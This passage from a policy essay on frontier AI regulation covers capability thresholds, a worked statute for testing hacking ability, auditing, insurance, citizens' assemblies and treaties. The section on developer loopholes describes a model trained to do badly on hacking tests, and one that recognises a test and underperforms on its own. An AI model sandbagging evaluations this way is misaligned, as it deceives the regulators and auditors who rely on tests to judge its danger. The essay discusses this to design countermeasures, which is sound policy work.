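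But the thresholds are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from Anthropic, "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Two honest experts could test the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies. The review gave Anthropic's framework a score of 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers, and recommended that thresholds match the tests a company runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for an outsider to check.

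A useful minimum standard would therefore require, for each risk, a named test, the result that triggers action, the safeguard that follows and evidence that the safeguard works. It would fail if the regulator relied on developers for advice and required only what they already do.

### What should trigger a duty?

Most current laws determine which models they cover by the amount of computing used in training. Developers can calculate this in advance, so they know whether a law will apply. But training computation is only a rough guide to danger. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. Developers can often get better results by letting a trained model work on a problem for longer, so two models with the same training can differ greatly in what they can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also objects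 that the thresholds rest on unverified technical assumptions.

A law could instead apply when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous. That is closer to what legislators care about, but a developer can't know whether the law applies until it has run the test, and a poor test can misclassify the model. Tests of general ability can also miss a specialised model that is dangerous in only one field.

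The sensible solution is to use both. An easily measured quantity, such as the amount of computing used in training, would determine which models a developer must test, and the test results would determine which models face expensive duties. *Beyond Training* similarly treats computing thresholds as a useful first screen.

### A law on hacking ability, worked through

The following statute would require outside testing of any model that can break into computer networks. All the numbers are invented.

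- **Models to screen.** The law covers any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and any other model that matches a covered one on public hacking tests.
- **The test.** The regulator keeps 20 simulated company networks secret. The developer connects its model to them, with tools at least as good as any customer will have. The model makes five attempts on each network, 100 in all, and crosses the threshold if it takes over a network without human help at least five times.
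- **The tester.** The regulator picks an outside laboratory by lot and pays it from a levy on developers. The laboratory repeats the test and tries to get past the model's safeguards.
- **The deadline.** The developer reports a crossing within three days, and the laboratory reports within 30. Until the regulator decides, the developer may not release the model or run it with internet access.
- **The decision and appeal.** The regulator has 10 days to clear the model or list the fixes it requires. The developer can demand a retest by a second laboratory within 15 days and then go to a court, which has 30 days to rule. The restrictions stay in force during an appeal but lapse if the regulator misses its own deadline.
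- **The penalty.** A developer that skips the test or breaks the restrictions pays up to 5% of its worldwide turnover and must withdraw the model.

A developer that accepted the result would wait up to 43 days, and one that used every appeal would wait about three months. The maximum fine would be $1.2 billion for the imaginary developer with a turnover of $24 billion and $400 million to gain from an early release. The fine would deter that developer if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above one in three.

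A short test could easily miss a model that succeeds once in every ten attempts on average, because that model has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. With 100 attempts and a threshold of five successes, the test would miss it only about 2% of the time. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because attempts on the same network aren't fully independent.

A developer's lawyers would still look for ways around the duty.

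| What a developer might do | How the text could answer |
|---|---|
| Connect the model with poor tools, so that it looks weak | Let the outside laboratory repeat any screening test, chosen at random, with its own tools |
| Train the model to do badly on hacking tests | Let the laboratory see training records and retrain a copy to do its best, and punish deliberate underperformance |
| Release a model just under the threshold, then sell better tools or longer running times | Test the most powerful version on sale, and retest after major changes |
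| Use the model only inside the company | Apply the duty from the first use with internet access |
| Call every version unfinished | Require a screening test every three months during training |
| Publish the model's parameters before the test | Treat publication as a release |
| Release the model through a foreign subsidiary | Cover anyone who offers the model in the country, and fine the parent company |

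The hardest problem is a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms without instruction from its developer. Rost argues that even full access to a model's parameters and training logs doesn't solve this. Retraining a copy may help, but a pass would still give less certainty than a fail.

Security companies could also object that the skills used to break into networks help to defend them. That is a good reason to base the decision on whether safeguards stop unvetted users from misusing the model, and to give vetted defenders early access.

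### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Mandatory incident reports can reveal dangers that tests missed. A yearly public count of the problems companies caught and fixed would make prevention more visible to voters.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, runs a public database of problems with medical devices. Rost rates the agency highly for accountability, partly because of this database.

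Safety reporting can fail because a company that admits a problem gets bad headlines, while a rival that hides one looks safer. Brundage and colleagues warn that this could lead developers to obscure safety information. A law could reduce the temptation to hide problems by keeping reports of minor ones confidential and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

Whistleblower protection makes concealment riskier. Suppose 20 employees know that a company has hidden an incident, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. If protection from dismissal raised each employee's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 88%. These figures are only a rough guide because employees influence one another, but they show why a small change in each employee's willingness to report can matter. The US securities regulator also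 pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

### Who should pay the auditor?

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too much. The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

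Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors. They often paid less for an audit than it would cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors presumably made up their readings. Auditors falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit in 29% of cases.

The researchers put half of the plants under a new system, chosen at random:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
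- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
- Another team made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of readings.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, even though the limits hadn't changed. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits seem to have worked because the regulator was ready to act on them.

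The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. It is still much stronger evidence than most ideas in AI policy have. A law could copy all four changes, with a second team repeating a random sample of each auditor's tests.

AI audits would be harder to recheck than a pollution meter's reading, because much of an AI auditor's work is judgement. There are also very few auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including perhaps 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for outside evaluations, but only if developers can find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage can let them go without one.

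Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit for AI companies. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the next level, auditors see more of the company's private information and rely less on its word. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels, so if a law required them today, auditors would end up claiming more certainty than they had.

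The same researchers want audit results to expire when a company makes an important change to its model. They also want a public body to license and discipline auditors, as the United States has for accountants. They say insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for audits, but they don't recommend one, because there is so little evidence on how they compare. The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors from a central fund rather than letting companies choose and pay them, though it did not test payment by insurers.

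### Liability and insurance

A developer that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful even if no regulator has thought of the particular danger. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $600 million to prevent the disaster.

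Leaking underground fuel tanks pose a smaller version of the problem. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) concluded in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines do too little when small firms can escape them by going bankrupt.

Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that expects to pay for a disaster will want to inspect the company and charge more for dangerous behaviour. When Michigan tank owners had to switch from a state clean-up fund to private insurance, the number of leaking tanks fell by more than 20% relative to surrounding states that kept their funds, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009) estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, because insurers gave owners a financial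 reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. The study compares private insurance with a state fund, though, so it doesn't show that insurance makes companies more careful than having no cover.

Insurance can make a company less careful, since someone else pays for its mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm most when the risk is catastrophic and the insurer specialises in one industry. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on what its inspectors find.

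Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement for frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so have a reason to monitor the other developers. The law would ban a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout also prefers holding developers liable without proof of carelessness, because an insurer could otherwise save money by helping a developer look careful in court.

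Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in this market, but he openly acknowledges its weaknesses. Insurers price risks fairly well when they know what to look for, but badly when a disaster surprises them. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the US government intervened. Tank insurers could also learn from thousands of leaks, while AI insurers have only a few serious incidents and no catastrophe to learn from, and they could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

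### An expert agency that can change the numbers

All these designs contain details that will go out of date. A legislature could decide the law's purpose, the companies it covers and the limits of the regulator's power, then leave the tests and thresholds to an expert agency.

The FDA has done something like this for medical AI. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, according to Rost. Once the agency approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review each time. Frontier developers update their models often, so a similar arrangement could save them and their regulator a lot of work. But most of the FDA's devices are narrow systems that its reviewers can understand, and the agency had not yet authorised one that uses generative AI. The FDA's record is therefore good evidence for delegation in general,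 but weaker evidence that an agency could keep up with frontier models.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A US statute should therefore state plainly that the agency may raise or lower thresholds.

It could also include a default that takes effect if the agency's leaders do nothing. For example, a computing threshold could fall by a factor of three each year, which matches the slowest improvement in training efficiency that Barnett cites. A threshold of 10^26 operations would drop to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. The rule would eventually cover small developers with harmless models, so the agency would need the power to stop lowering the threshold if it published its reasons.

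A levy on developers would protect the agency from some budget cuts, but not from a president who appoints someone opposed to its purpose.

### Giving the public a lasting say

An agency that mostly hears from developers may come to see the issue as they do, especially after public attention has moved on. Governments usually try to balance this by inviting written comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three such consultations on AI.

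| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Models with openly available parameters | A national plan for AI |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Time to respond | Two months in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | Just over a week in 2024 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Visible influence | A temporary group of experts | None found | None found |

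Colombia's government published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that it had used the comments, but the plan did not show where. The US government asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia did best, holding public meetings and reporting on what it had heard. It also formed an expert group in response to submissions that asked for specialist oversight, but the group stopped work in September 2024.

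Aaronson and Moreno relied mostly on published documents, so they could have missed changes that officials made without explaining why. A government shouldn't just obey a few hundred people who chose to write in. But people have little reason to take part in another consultation if the last one had no visible effect on the final policy.

Citizens' assemblies choose their members partly by lot and give them time to learn about a subject. In November 2025 the Swiss university EPFL held one on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies, 177 of them from people willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of these people, weighting the draw so that the group roughly matched the population in age, sex, education and politics.

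The assembly's 40 members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term research funding, labels for work made by humans and legislation on ethics. The proposals were only advice because a university had organised the assembly. No law had followed when the final report appeared three months later.

Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held an assembly in spring 2026 on how its own offices should use AI. The organisers sent out more than 15,000 letters and selected 29 residents, who met for about 40 hours. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the residents wanted humans to stay responsible for decisions about people's rights and benefits, and the county to disclose its AI systems and have them checked regularly. The county council had promised in advance to respond to the proposals but had not yet decided whether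 to adopt them, and adopting them would not bind any frontier developer.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation for a permanent citizens' assembly in Britain. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) suggests that the public should set the priorities and experts work out the details. He points to Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as officials introduced new ways to consult citizens. But Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic well, so consultation may explain little of the rise.

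Ireland offers better evidence that assemblies can change the law. Its parliament set up a citizens' assembly that recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in 2018. Politicians had committed to considering the assembly's results, and voters could decide the question with a yes or no. A law on AI could copy that commitment by requiring a new assembly every two years and requiring the legislature to hold a recorded vote on each of its main proposals within six months. Legislators could still reject the proposals, but they couldn't wait for another disaster before considering them.

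### A treaty that tightens over time

National laws leave each government worried that a rival will race ahead. Countries can begin with a modest agreement and strengthen it, as they did with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It first required rich countries only to halve their use of five ozone-damaging chemicals, known as CFCs, by the end of the 1990s.

The treaty also set up a procedure for tightening its rules. Scientific and technical panels review the evidence at least every four years. Member countries can then speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most rich and most developing countries. The new schedule binds every member without another ratification, but adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment.

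In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end the use of CFCs in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. They also created a fund to help poorer countries and restricted trade with non-members. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-damaging chemicals that the treaty controls.

A treaty on AI could begin with shared incident reports and tests of the few largest models, then let its members vote to lower the thresholds. But most of the differences between AI and CFCs make agreement harder.

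Limits on AI training would be harder to verify than the ban on CFCs. CFCs end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. But no instrument can detect a secret training run from another continent. Inspectors could count chips and visit large data centres, but they would find it much harder to tell what the chips were computing.

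A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Frontier AI development is similarly concentrated, which makes it easier to start negotiations. But anyone can copy a published model, and cheaper training will allow more companies to build dangerous ones.

**Substitutes.** DuPont eventually supported phasing out CFCs because it could develop and sell replacements. A government that gives up superintelligence has no harmless substitute that offers the same military and economic advantage. Narrower AI systems, such as those for medicine, could provide only some of the benefits.

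### Could a moratorium serve a country's own interest?

Roussel and colleagues' model of two states racing to superintelligence also gives the exact conditions under which each would pause voluntarily. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the advantage of coming first. A catastrophe harms each state by *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while pausing removes that risk.

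A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause if

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

If it expects its rival to race, it will pause only if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × *q* − 1

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *σ* measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. The table gives values of *C* for a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1). A value of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

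| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Inspections would help most where the outcome depends on whether rivals trust each other. If two equal rivals thought a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good, each would pause once it was sure the other had. If they thought it would be only as bad as winning would be good, each would race even with perfect inspections.

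Sharing the benefits would also help. If the loser could expect 30% of what the winner gains (*W* = 0.7), the two limits for equal rivals would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. A treaty could promise to share the benefits, much as the Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to take part.

The model doesn't show that a moratorium is likely, because nobody knows *C* and leaders act on their estimates of it. Roussel and colleagues think these estimates are rising, but most of their evidence from governments dates from 2023 and 2024, and it includes the Biden order that Trump revoked.

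They also acknowledge that real rivals choose repeatedly, may disagree about the cost and face elections, and that more competitors would probably make a pause harder to sustain. The model also assumes that a state that pauses can still win the race later, and that its superintelligence will then be completely safe. This favours a moratorium more than they stress, because a pause that might last for decades, or end with the danger unsolved, would be worth much less to the leader.

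### How strong is the evidence for each mechanism?

| Mechanism | Obstacle it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks with a legal minimum | Companies can write vague promises and later weaken them | Weak: companies have acted on some of their own thresholds, but a regulator's minimum is untested |
| Duties triggered by measured capabilities | Computing thresholds miss some dangerous models | Weak: the reasoning is good, but models may hide what they can do |
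| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Outsiders can't see failures, and voters can't see prevention | Moderate in other industries, weak for AI |
| Audits by assigned auditors, paid from a central fund | Auditors depend on the companies they check | Strong for pollution in Gujarat, untested for AI |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Companies can't pay for the worst disasters they might cause | Moderate for fuel tanks, weak for unfamiliar catastrophes |
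| An expert agency with a clear mandate | Technical rules go out of date faster than legislatures can change them | Moderate for medical devices, weak for frontier models |
| Written consultations | Officials hear mainly from industry and other insiders | Weak: three governments showed little sign of using the comments |
| Citizens' assemblies with a guaranteed vote | Public attention fades between incidents | Moderate for a yes-or-no question in Ireland, weak for AI |
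| A treaty that members can tighten by vote | Each country fears that its rivals will race ahead | Strong for the ozone layer, weak for AI |
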